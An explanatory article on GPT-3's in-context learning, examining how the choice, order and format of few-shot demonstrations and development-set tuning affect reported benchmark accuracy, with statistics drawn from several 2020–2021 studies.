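# Few-shot prompt sensitivity in GPT-3 and the reported gains from prompt design

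## How GPT-3 is given a task in a prompt

GPT-3 is a large language model that the AI company OpenAI presented in May 2020. It can label a film review, translate a sentence or answer a trivia question without being trained for that specific task. The user types in a prompt, which usually contains a few solved examples of the task followed by an unsolved one, and the model answers by continuing the text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. Other researchers soon found that the model's accuracy could depend heavily on the choice of examples, their layout and even their order.

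### Predicting the next word

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with the rest going to "your" and "that". To produce longer text, a program picks one word, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the result. Strictly, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most common English words are a single token.

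The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. In the notation of Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, this is

$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{t-1}, \dots, w_1).$$

A neural network computes the probabilities using its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with the sole objective of predicting the next token.

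A task can be given to GPT-3 as text to continue, because answers tend to follow questions in ordinary text. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species* and the marker "A:", a good model should give a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin". Classification can also be phrased as a sentence to complete. A lecture from Vassar College (2025) uses the prompt 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is' and then looks at how probable "positive" is as the next word.

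OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers learned in training). Brown and colleagues use the name "GPT-3" alone only for the largest. Other researchers also use it for smaller sizes, and some of the best-known findings on prompt sensitivity come from the 2.7-billion-parameter version, so the size is worth checking when a result is reported for "GPT-3". All eight sizes have a context window of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, which must hold both the prompt and the answer.

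### The parts of a few-shot prompt

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, open with a prompt short enough to take apart completely:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The top two lines are demonstrations, or solved examples. The last line contains the test input, "Amazing.", and stops where the label should go. Someone who wants to classify a thousand reviews runs the model a thousand times, changing only the test input.

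The format is the template that turns a review and its label into text. Here it consists of the word "Input:", the review, the word "Sentiment:" and the label. The task doesn't require this layout, and Zhao and colleagues wrote 15 formats for film reviews, including one with the question "Positive Review?" and the answer Yes or No, one written like an encyclopedia page quoting a critic, and one that ends in a star rating of 5 or 0. So the format also determines the label words, which stand for the classes. A format can include an instruction too. The film-review prompt has none, but for a harder task with 14 topics, the same researchers began the prompt with a sentence listing all the topics.

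Someone then has to choose the demonstrations. This prompt has two, one from each class, which makes it "two-shot". A random draw is often less balanced. If a dataset is half positive and half negative, one in eight random draws of four demonstrations will contain only one class. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues drew demonstrations at random and did not balance the labels.

Finally, the demonstrations have to appear in some order. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders, and eight have 40,320. Order can matter because the network processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the second demonstration depends on the first. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, few people think about the order of the training examples.

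### Reading off the answer

For the film-review prompt, GPT-3 does not need to write anything. The experimenter looks up two numbers in the model's distribution over the next token, the probability of "Positive" and the probability of "Negative", and takes the larger. Suppose "Positive" gets 0.30, "Negative" gets 0.20, and the remaining half goes to words like "Great" and "Very". Only the label words count. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the prediction is Positive. With more classes the rule is the same: if $v_c$ is the label word for class $c$, the predicted class is

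$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c} \; p(v_c \mid \text{prompt}).$$

This is a comparison between particular words. Replacing "Positive" with "good" changes the numbers, even though the class means the same thing.

Some tasks offer whole phrases to choose from, and then a complication arises. Each extra token multiplies in another factor below one, so long options would tend to lose simply for being long. Brown and colleagues therefore compare the average likelihood per token on most multiple-choice tasks. On three datasets they use a different correction and divide by how probable the option is after a bare "Answer:",

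$$\frac{P(\text{completion} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{completion} \mid \text{answer context})},$$

which removes the advantage of phrases that are likely in any setting.

When a task has no fixed list of answers to compare, the model generates free text. Zhao and colleagues take the most probable token at every step until the model produces a line break. Brown and colleagues use beam search, which extends several candidate continuations at once (four in their case) and keeps the best. Experimenters then score the output against a reference answer. Exact match gives credit only for an identical string, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the right answer is "american airlines" and the model writes "american", exact match gives zero. F1 gives 0.67, because everything the model wrote was right but it found only half of the answer. For translation, the usual measure is BLEU,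 which counts word sequences in common with a human translation.

### Shots and weights

Brown and colleagues define their settings by the number of demonstrations in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction in plain language. A one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt includes as many as the context window allows, typically 10 to 100. Later experiments often used fewer, partly to save money. Zhao and colleagues, for example, stopped their main comparison at eight because longer prompts made OpenAI's paid service too expensive.

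The model's weights do not change in any of the three settings. Fine-tuning, the usual method in 2020, instead continues training on labelled examples of the task (at least thousands, often far more) and produces a changed copy of the model for each task. With in-context learning, one copy serves every task, and editing the prompt immediately gives a new classifier.

It is unclear whether "learning" is the right word for this, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. The model might learn a new task from the demonstrations, or it might only recognise one it had learned in training. They suspect the answer varies by task. The ability to translate must come from training, since nobody could learn French from a page of examples, but unscrambling words or using a made-up word in a sentence seem more like new tasks. The term "in-context learning" covers both possibilities.

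### Data for choosing and data for scoring

Machine-learning researchers normally split their labelled data into three sets. University College Cork's *Model Selection* course slides suggest using about 60% for training, 20% for validation (also called development) and 20% for testing. The researcher trains every candidate on the training set, measures each on the validation set and picks the one with the lowest error. The researcher then trains that candidate once more on the training and validation sets combined before running it on the test set.

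The last step is necessary because the best of many scores is partly luck. If twenty prompts are each correct on 70% of reviews in the long run, and each is tried on its own sample of 100 labelled reviews, the measured accuracies will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the highest will on average be around 78%. On new reviews, the winning prompt would still average 70%. If the prompts share one sample, as they usually would, their errors are partly correlated and the inflation is smaller, but not zero. O'Reilly's *Using a hold-out test set* gives the general rule that a validation score no longer estimates the error on new data once someone has used it to choose between options.

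How much this matters depends on the amount of data. With 10,000 reviews per prompt, the same comparison of twenty equally good prompts would overstate the winner's accuracy by less than one point. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, even though contestants repeatedly checked their entries on the same held-out data before a fresh test set decided the final ranking. Overfitting is a greater concern when the validation set is tiny, as some are in few-shot research. One has only 57 examples, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost two points.

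Few-shot learning has a further problem that a clean test set does not solve. A researcher who puts four demonstrations in the prompt, but picked that prompt by trying many on 1,000 labelled reviews, has used 1,004 labelled examples. The test score may be a perfectly good estimate of how well that prompt works. It is not an estimate of what someone with four labelled reviews could expect. (Researchers later gave the stricter case, where every choice comes from the few given examples, the name "true few-shot learning".)

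### The datasets and the headline result

This research often uses the same few datasets. SST-2 is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE*, a benchmark by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018). AGNews is a set of news articles that Zhang, Zhao and LeCun assembled for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015). CB, RTE and WiC are part of SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE. LAMA, by Petroni and colleagues, tests factual knowledge.

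| Dataset | Task | Possible answers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is favourable | Positive, Negative | 67,000 training, 1,800 test |
| AGNews | Name the topic of a news article | World, Sports, Business, Technology | 120,000 training, 7,600 test |
| CB | Decide whether the writer of a short text is committed to a given statement | True, False, Neither | 250 training, 57 validation, 250 test |
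| RTE | Decide whether a text implies a given statement | True, False | 2,500 training, 278 validation, 300 test |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | Yes, No | 6,000 training, 638 validation, 1,400 test |
| LAMA | Complete a fact, such as a person's place of birth | Any single token | Up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 Wikidata relations, plus other collections |
| SuperGLUE | Eight language tasks, including CB, RTE and WiC | Varies | Average of the eight task scores |

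Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, weight the eight tasks equally, first averaging the measures for any task that has two. They keep the test labels private and limit each user to two submissions a day and six a month, so that nobody can tune a system to the test set by trial and error. They estimate human performance at 89.8.

GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on that test set, using 32 demonstrations per task drawn at random from the training sets, or 256 labelled examples in all. It drew attention for outscoring BERT-Large, a strong 340-million-parameter model from 2018, which scored 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system scored much higher, at 89.0.

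GPT-3's scores varied widely around this average. It beat BERT-Large on four of the eight tasks. It got 92.0% on COPA, where the task is to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event, and 49.4% on WiC, where random guessing would get 50%. On CB, its accuracy was 75.6%, but its F1 averaged over the three classes was only 52.0. This gap would appear if the model did reasonably well on the two common classes but almost never got the rare "Neither" class right.

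Each of these numbers comes from particular prompts that someone had to write. A year earlier, Petroni and colleagues had found that, for some facts, changing the template gave other models better or worse results, and they concluded that their scores were only a lower bound on what a model knows. For GPT-3, this leaves open why the score changes when the task and weights stay the same but the prompt changes, and what a reported score measures if someone chose the prompt because it did well on labelled data.

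## What the GPT-3 paper tuned and what it left to chance

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks. For each one, they had to choose how many demonstrations to use, which ones, how to word them, and how to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. They describe the general procedure in about a page, and their appendices contain a sample prompt for almost every task and a full table of scores. They made some of these choices using labelled data and others at random, and they do not explain the rest.

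| Choice | Basis | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Number of demonstrations | Labelled data | A few values tried on the development set, if the task also had an available test set |
| Scoring rule for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE | Labelled data | Kept because it helped on the development set |
| Which demonstrations, in which order | Chance | A random draw, usually a new one for each test question |
| Wording for WiC | Trial and error | Several versions tried, on data that the paper does not specify |
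| Wording and label words for other tasks | Not stated | One final version printed for each |
| One or two line breaks between demonstrations | Not stated | "Depending on the task" |
| Beam search settings | Earlier work | Four candidates at once, with a length penalty of 0.6 |

### Choices made on the development set

More demonstrations usually helped GPT-3, but not always, so when a task had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best one on the test set. They chose 15 for LAMBADA, where each demonstration is a whole passage, and 100 for OpenBookQA, where each is a short science question. They do not list the numbers they rejected.

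This search does not seem to have raised scores much on ARC, a set of school science questions in an easy and a hard version. On the hard test set, GPT-3 got 51.5% with 50 demonstrations and 53.2% with one. On the easy set, it got 70.1% with 50 and 71.2% with one. The differences are small enough to be chance, but 50 demonstrations had no visible advantage over one. Brown and colleagues had less to tune for SuperGLUE, because they used 32 demonstrations on all eight tasks, as many as would reliably fit in the context window.

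The scoring rule for some multiple-choice questions also depended on labelled data. On three datasets, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE (English exams for middle and high schools), Brown and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", instead of averaging per token.

One ARC question in their appendix is about George, who wants to warm his hands by rubbing them, and asks which skin surface will produce the most heat. The options include "dry palms" and "wet palms". Suppose that after the question the model gives "wet palms" a probability of 0.0009 and "dry palms" 0.0006. Wet palms would win, and averaging per token would not change this if both phrases have the same number of tokens. But suppose also that after a bare "Answer:", with no question at all, "wet palms" gets 0.00003 and "dry palms" only 0.00001. The ratios are then

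$$\text{wet palms: } \frac{0.0009}{0.00003} = 30, \qquad \text{dry palms: } \frac{0.0006}{0.00001} = 60.$$

Dividing each answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question favours the right answer, "dry palms", because the question made it 60 times more likely and "wet palms" only 30 times more likely. "Wet palms" had the higher probability before this division only because the model assigns that phrase a higher probability in general. Zhao and colleagues later studied this tendency in label words as "common token bias".

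Brown and colleagues used the ratio on these datasets because it brought an "additional benefit as measured on the development set". They do not report how large the benefit was or on how many other datasets they tried it. Luck could have inflated the results very little, because they were choosing between two scoring rules, but someone with only a handful of labelled exam questions could not reliably have made the same choice.

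Other developers then adopted the rule. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) followed the GPT-3 paper's setup and used the rule on OpenBookQA when comparing the Falcon models with Google's PaLM. By then, a decision made on a development set in 2020 had become part of how people ran the benchmark.

### Why random demonstrations are a fair test

For each question in the evaluation set, Brown and colleagues drew a new set of demonstrations at random from the task's training data, without searching for good ones. LAMBADA and StoryCloze (choosing the right ending for a short story) have no training set, so they drew from the development set instead. For the original Winograd schemas, 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, they had to draw from the same collection they were testing on.

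A new draw for every question has a useful statistical effect. Suppose half of all possible draws give a prompt that is right 90% of the time, and the other half give one that is right 60% of the time. A researcher who draws once and keeps that prompt for the whole test will report about 90% or about 60%, depending on luck. A researcher who draws several times and compares the results can simply keep the 90% prompt. But with a fresh draw for each of 1,000 questions, about 500 questions get a good prompt and about 500 get a bad one. The score will be close to 75%, with a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. If $a(D)$ is the accuracy with a particular set of demonstrations $D$ in a particular order, the test estimates the average

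$$\mathbb{E}_D[a(D)]$$

and not the value for one lucky or unlucky $D$. Since a random draw also puts the demonstrations in a random order, the average covers order as well as choice.

The procedure hides how much accuracy varies between prompts. A score of 75% could come from prompts that are each right 75% of the time, or from the mixture above, and the difference matters to a user who has to write one prompt. Brown and colleagues do estimate the error for one dataset, ANLI, where the model has to decide whether one text follows from another. They put the standard deviation at 1.2% for 1,500 questions, about what the number of questions alone would produce. They kept the wording the same throughout, so the estimate does not include variation from changes in wording.

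Redrawing the demonstrations for each test question uses many more labelled examples than the 256 reported for SuperGLUE, which count only one prompt per task. On WiC, 1,400 test questions with 32 demonstrations each require 44,800 draws from a training set of 6,000, so nearly every training example would appear in some prompt. The model isn't trained on these examples, because nothing carries over from one prompt to the next. The score is still a fair estimate of average performance with 32 demonstrations, but measuring it took far more than 32 labelled examples.

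For two SuperGLUE tasks, WSC (another pronoun test) and MultiRC (questions about a passage), Brown and colleagues instead drew one random set of demonstrations and used it for every question. They give no reason for the exception. Nothing suggests they chose the set for its score, but the results on these tasks depend on the luck of a single draw. The 80.1% on WSC, one of GPT-3's better SuperGLUE results, is therefore less certain than it would be if they had redrawn the demonstrations for each question.

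### When the format changed along with the demonstrations

LAMBADA contains passages from books, and the task is to predict the last word. An ordinary language model has no way of knowing that it should stop after one word, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues dealt with this by turning the passage into a fill-in-the-blank exercise:

```
Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. -> Bob
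```

Several demonstrations in this form can lead GPT-3 to answer with exactly one word. With them it scored 86.4%, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier system. With one demonstration it scored only 72.5%, below the 76.2% it scored with none.

The zero-shot score comes from a format without the blank, so going from zero to one demonstration changed both the format and the number of demonstrations. Going from one to 15 changed only the number, and this added 13.9 points for the largest model. The blank probably made the task harder until the model had enough examples to recognise the pattern, as Brown and colleagues also suggest. All eight model sizes did worse with one demonstration than with none. The smallest fell from 42.7% to 22.0% and was still at 22.0% with 15 demonstrations.

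*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced T0, raises further doubts about comparing the 86.4% with older results. Besides the new format, the GPT-3 team used a version of the dataset without the official lowercasing and tokenization, and an estimated 57% of the test passages were in GPT-3's training data. The overlap matters less for measuring the effect of the format, since each format was tested on the same passages. The GPT-3 team also found that the score on passages without overlap was within 0.5% of the full score.

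In translation, too, the format changed along with the number of demonstrations. The zero-shot prompt asks a question ("What is the ... translation of ..."), while the one-shot and few-shot prompts put an equals sign between a sentence and its translation. From Romanian to English, GPT-3 scored 19.9 BLEU with no demonstrations, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first demonstration, when the format also changed. Brown and colleagues credit the single demonstration with an average gain of more than 7 BLEU over the six language directions, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the new format in their results.

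Brown and colleagues report trying several wordings for only one benchmark, WiC, a word-sense task on which GPT-3 scored 49.4%. None of the wordings achieved "strong performance". In the appendix version, the question is whether the word "is used in the same way in the two sentences above". Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 is weak at comparing two pieces of text, since it also did fairly poorly on RTE and CB.

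Brown and colleagues report a zero-shot WiC score of exactly 0.00 for every model size and do not explain it. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of zero looks more like a problem with how the experimenters read the answers than a measurement of what the model knows about words.

The meaning of "a demonstration" varies between tasks. For MultiRC, a demonstration is a question, which can have several candidate answers, each with its own label. The sample prompts for RACE contain an article, three questions with their answers, and then the question for the model. It is unclear whether the three answered questions count as demonstrations.

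Details like these may partly explain why other researchers have had trouble reproducing the scores. *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering* (2022) describes an attempt to reproduce them on three sets of factual questions, using OpenAI's paid service. The researchers used the published "Q:" and "A:" format with 64 random demonstrations, then a format from a public evaluation toolkit. For both model sizes they tried, their scores were almost always lower than those in the GPT-3 paper, and the gap was largest in the few-shot setting. Undocumented choices could explain the gap, but OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the models in its service, so they may have differed from those in the paper.

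### Development scores reported as results

Some benchmarks keep their test labels private, so researchers have to send their system or its answers to a server for scoring. GPT-3 was often too large for this. Brown and colleagues submitted only the largest model's few-shot results, and only for SuperGLUE, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and PIQA (physical common sense). All other results on these three benchmarks are development scores, as are all the results on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense, and on CoQA, QuAC, DROP and SQuAD 2.0, which test reading comprehension.

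Choosing prompts on the development sets would inflate any results reported on those same sets. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives a rule for tuning the number of demonstrations, but only for tasks with a separate test set available. The rule therefore does not cover HellaSwag, for example, and the paper does not describe how the 20 demonstrations used there were chosen.

The three benchmarks with both kinds of score give some idea of the size of the problem. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 71.2% on both sets. On PIQA it got 82.3% on the development set and 82.8% on the test set. SuperGLUE is less tidy. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, list GPT-3's development scores for each of the eight tasks, which makes a comparison possible:

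| Task | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| CB | 82.1 | 75.6 |
| COPA | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| RTE | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| WiC | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| WSC | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| MultiRC (all answers to a question correct) | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| ReCoRD | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| SuperGLUE average | 73.2 | 71.8 |

Test scores are lower than development scores on five tasks and higher on two. Several of the sets are small, so most of this could be noise. The drop on WiC is less easily explained that way, because 5.9 points is about two and a half standard errors with 638 development questions and 1,400 test questions. WiC is also the task with several wordings, and picking the best of them on the development set would produce a drop, though probably not one this large. If ten wordings were all no better than guessing, the best would score about 53% on average on 638 questions, below the observed 55.3%.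 However, one fairly large difference among eight tasks is not very surprising.

A 1.4-point gap in the average does matter for one of the paper's claims. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 needs fewer than eight demonstrations per task to beat a fine-tuned BERT-Large on SuperGLUE. They base this on a plot of GPT-3's development scores with BERT-Large's score as a horizontal line, though they warn in the caption that the two are not directly comparable. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who reviewed the paper in late May 2020, objected that they drew the line anyway, and without error bars. The objection seems fair, since GPT-3 led by only 2.8 points on the test set with 32 demonstrations.

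The review's larger complaint was that the paper has many plots of performance against model size but only two against the number of demonstrations. On the SuperGLUE plot, Nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first demonstration and a mostly flat line after it, whereas one would hope for continued gains from a model that learns as it reads. Brown and colleagues describe the same curve as a steady improvement.

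### Did the authors design their prompts?

In a later comment under the review, Nostalgebraist wrote that other people had got much better results from GPT-3 with some work on the prompt, while the original paper had put "basically no effort into prompt design". Perez and colleagues, however, who later tested how well prompts can be chosen without extra labelled data, cite the GPT-3 paper as an example of "tuned few-shot learning", because it tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to improve validation accuracy.

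Most of the sample prompts use plain wording. The arithmetic prompts are questions such as "What is 17 minus 14?", and BoolQ, CB, RTE and WiC all use the words "question:" and "answer:". Brown and colleagues mention no systematic search for better wording. LAMBADA is the clear exception, because they designed its format to solve a specific problem and explain why it works.

A few other prompts look as if someone had experimented, though there is no record of what else the team tried. The MultiRC prompt begins with "READING COMPREHENSION ANSWER KEY", and the WSC prompt with "Final Exam with Answer Key". These headings suit a model that continues text, because correct answers are likely to follow an answer key, but someone could have thought of them without testing them on labelled data.

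Perez and colleagues are plainly right in their charge about the number of demonstrations, since Brown and colleagues say so themselves. The scoring rule for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE would have been a second good example. The only direct evidence about phrasings comes from WiC. Those trials were probably run on the development set, an inference based on SuperGLUE's restrictions on test submissions. Perez and colleagues thank two GPT-3 authors, Benjamin Mann and Gretchen Krueger, for feedback on their paper. People who knew what had happened therefore probably had a chance to correct the description, although being thanked does not mean that they agreed with it.

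The two accounts are compatible because one concerns the amount of work and the other concerns the use of labelled data. Trying three values on a large development set takes an afternoon but uses every label in it, while someone who spends a month on wording might rely on intuition and use no labels. The GPT-3 paper seems to have involved little work on wording and some use of labelled data, mostly to choose other settings.

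If so, GPT-3 might score higher than the paper reports when given a good prompt, and someone with only 32 labelled examples might get slightly lower scores. WiC may be a task where a better prompt would help. Another commenter under the review reported that Matt Brockman, an early user of GPT-3, had closed half of the gap to fine-tuned models by changing the prompt. This claim is second-hand and comes with no details about the test, but Brown and colleagues published no scores for the wordings they rejected, so their results don't show how much a better one would have helped either.

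## How far accuracy moves with the examples, their order and the format

Brown and colleagues drew new demonstrations for almost every test question, which averaged out the differences between prompts. In 2021, two other groups kept one set of demonstrations for a whole test, then changed part of the prompt and reran the test. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, focused on the order of the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues varied the order, the choice of demonstrations and the format.

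### The same reviews in a different order

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four film reviews from SST-2, kept the format fixed, and tested the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with each set in all 24 orders. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Guessing would get about 50%, and a model fine-tuned on the full training set gets about 95%.

Changing the order of just two examples can have a large effect on accuracy. With a prompt that showed a negative review of a Disney sequel and then a positive review of a quiet independent film, the same model got 88.5%. With the two reviews swapped, it got 51.3%, about what it would score by giving every review the same label.

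In these experiments, order mattered at least as much as which reviews were in the prompt. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the two effects are also of similar size in newer models. Lu and colleagues also found that order mattered when they tested a single set of two positive and two negative reviews in all 24 orders on several sizes of GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, especially with the smaller models.

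The label "2.7 billion" is doubtful, however. Both groups used OpenAI's paid service, which offered four GPT-3 models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, without official parameter counts. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran all four on benchmarks from the GPT-3 paper. On HellaSwag they scored 43.4%, 54.5%, 68.5% and 78.1%, none close to the paper's 62.8% for its 2.7-billion-parameter model. They best matched the paper's models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also used a model they labelled 13B, so if they ordered the models correctly by size, their "2.7B" model was Ada or Babbage and smaller than they thought.

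### Standard deviation and range

A range such as 54.3% to 93.4% comes from the best and worst prompts. Most of the results in both papers are instead averages with a standard deviation. For $m$ prompts with accuracies $a_1, \dots, a_m$ and average $\bar{a}$, this is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j-\bar{a})^2},$$

which measures how far a typical prompt is from the average. It is not the uncertainty of the average itself, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ if the prompts are independent draws.

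In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew SST-2 demonstrations at random five times and got accuracies of 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. The range is 8.9 points and the standard deviation 3.6. A standard deviation this large can come from one bad prompt. Without the 86.9% draw, the range would be 1.9 points and the standard deviation 0.8.

The range also tends to grow with the number of prompts tested. If accuracies followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the best and worst prompts would differ on average by about 8 points among five prompts, 14 among 24, and 20 among 240. Zhao and colleagues tried 240 prompts in their experiment on order, and their 39-point gap is an extreme case. When they drew five random sets of four reviews for the same model, the standard deviation was 10.2 points, which implies that two prompts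 would typically differ by 11 or 12 points.

Zhao and colleagues report that the 175-billion-parameter model, given four demonstrations, averaged 93.6% on SST-2 with a standard deviation of 3.3. On CB, where the model has to decide whether a writer is committed to a statement, it averaged 45.2% with a standard deviation of 19.4. These standard deviations are imprecise because each comes from only five draws. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could be as low as 12 for CB and as high as 9 or 10 for SST-2, but CB would still be the less stable task.

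### What a small test adds to the spread

Some of the measured spread comes from having few test questions. Lu and colleagues used at most 256 per dataset to limit the cost. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent questions as

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 256 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points at an accuracy of 71.2%, the largest GPT-3's average on Subj, a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective. This noise comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes it from the noise of a model answering the same question differently each time. Classification by label-word probabilities has almost none of the second kind, since it involves no random sampling.

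Sampling error explains little of the spread on Subj. The standard deviation there was 7.3 points, and variances add, so even if every prompt had been tested on its own 256 questions, the spread without sampling error would be

$$\sqrt{7.3^2 - 2.8^2} \approx 6.7.$$

The correction should be even smaller when every prompt is tested on the same questions, because an unusually hard sample lowers every score and leaves the differences between prompts mostly unchanged. Miller recommends comparing models question by question for this reason.

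On SST-2, the largest GPT-3 had an average accuracy of 93.9%, with a standard deviation across prompts of 0.6 percentage points, or one or two reviews out of 256. If each prompt had been tested on a separate sample of 256 reviews, sampling alone would have produced a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the prompts probably failed on mostly the same reviews.

Smaller test sets exaggerate the range of accuracy more. If 24 orders all had a true accuracy of 70%, and each was tested on its own 256 questions, the best would still appear to beat the worst by about 11 points by chance.

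### Format and label words

Zhao and colleagues then kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and varied the format. They plotted ten of their 15 SST-2 formats for the 2.7B model. Some formats gave higher average accuracy than others, but with all ten, accuracy still depended heavily on which four reviews were in the prompt.

These formats often differ in both layout and label words, so if one works better, the reason could be either or both.

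Lu and colleagues tested four SST-2 formats on GPT-2, and two of them differ only in the label words. The averages, in percent, cover five sets of demonstrations in 24 orders:

| Format | Label words | 0.3B | 0.8B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Review:", "Sentiment:" | positive, negative | 61.0 | 74.5 | 66.8 |
| "Review:", "Sentiment:" | good, bad | 68.3 | 70.3 | 54.5 |
| "Input:", "Prediction:" | positive, negative | 63.9 | 66.6 | 80.4 |
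| The sentence, then "It was" | good, bad | 59.2 | 63.7 | 69.1 |

Replacing "positive" and "negative" with "good" and "bad" lowered average accuracy by 12 points for the 1.5B model but raised it by 7 for the 0.3B model. The best format was also different for each of the three model sizes. With standard deviations of 6 to 13 points, some of these differences could be due to chance, but the 26-point gap between the best and worst formats for the 1.5B model probably isn't.

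### Whether a good order works for another model

If a good order worked for every model, someone could find it cheaply on a small model and then use it on a large one. To test this, Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orders of their four SST-2 reviews by accuracy for each model and compared the rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

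where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of order $i$, and $n$ is 24. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Between the 2.7B and 175B models, the correlation was 0.05.

They also checked whether the pattern of labels transferred between models, regardless of which reviews were used. Two positive and two negative reviews allow six patterns, such as both positives first or the two labels alternating. The rankings of these patterns again seemed unrelated across models.

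The correlation of 0.05 does not rule out a weak preference shared by the two models. Order hardly changed the 175B model's accuracy on SST-2, so a few reviews out of 256 may have decided which orders ranked highest. A ranking that is mostly noise would correlate only weakly with the other model's ranking even if the two shared a preference. The comparison of label patterns is also very imprecise, because unrelated rankings of only six items often have correlations of 0.4 or more in either direction.

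The comparison between two GPT-2 models is more convincing. One order got 88.7% with the 1.5B model and 51.6% with the 0.8B model, and a 37-point drop is too large to be sampling error on 256 reviews. So a good order for one small model may not work for another. The largest model had little to gain from a good order on SST-2. Lu and colleagues then chose orders separately for each model, using an entropy-based method that needs no extra labels.

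### More demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues found only partial support for the idea that more demonstrations raise accuracy and make it depend less on luck. They tested five random sets for each number of demonstrations. The average accuracies are below in percent, with standard deviations in parentheses. The TREC task is to name the type of answer a question needs, such as a number or a place, and the DBPedia task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics.

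| Dataset | Model | None | One | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7B | 57.2 | 67.3 (7.9) | 59.1 (10.2) | 54.0 (4.3) |
| SST-2 | 175B | 71.6 | 93.3 (2.8) | 93.6 (3.3) | 95.6 (1.0) |
| AGNews | 2.7B | 44.7 | 33.0 (5.1) | 43.3 (8.3) | 50.8 (7.8) |
| AGNews | 175B | 43.9 | 62.1 (6.3) | 61.0 (10.9) | 79.1 (2.6) |
| TREC | 2.7B | 31.0 | 24.3 (6.4) | 25.8 (11.5) | 29.3 (8.0) |
| TREC | 175B | 47.4 | 57.7 (6.0) | 60.2 (7.6) | 45.6 (4.0) |
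| DBPedia | 2.7B | 36.0 | 25.9 (4.4) | 61.0 (12.8) | 72.6 (4.5) |
| DBPedia | 175B | 22.0 | 79.3 (3.0) | 84.6 (5.8) | 82.3 (7.8) |
| CB | 2.7B | 44.6 | 33.8 (16.6) | 43.5 (11.9) | 43.9 (8.4) |
| CB | 175B | 30.4 | 50.9 (6.7) | 45.2 (19.4) | 59.6 (11.3) |
| RTE | 2.7B | 44.8 | 49.6 (2.9) | 44.0 (1.4) | 49.2 (1.9) |
| RTE | 175B | 57.8 | 62.9 (2.7) | 58.7 (11.9) | 66.2 (5.8) |

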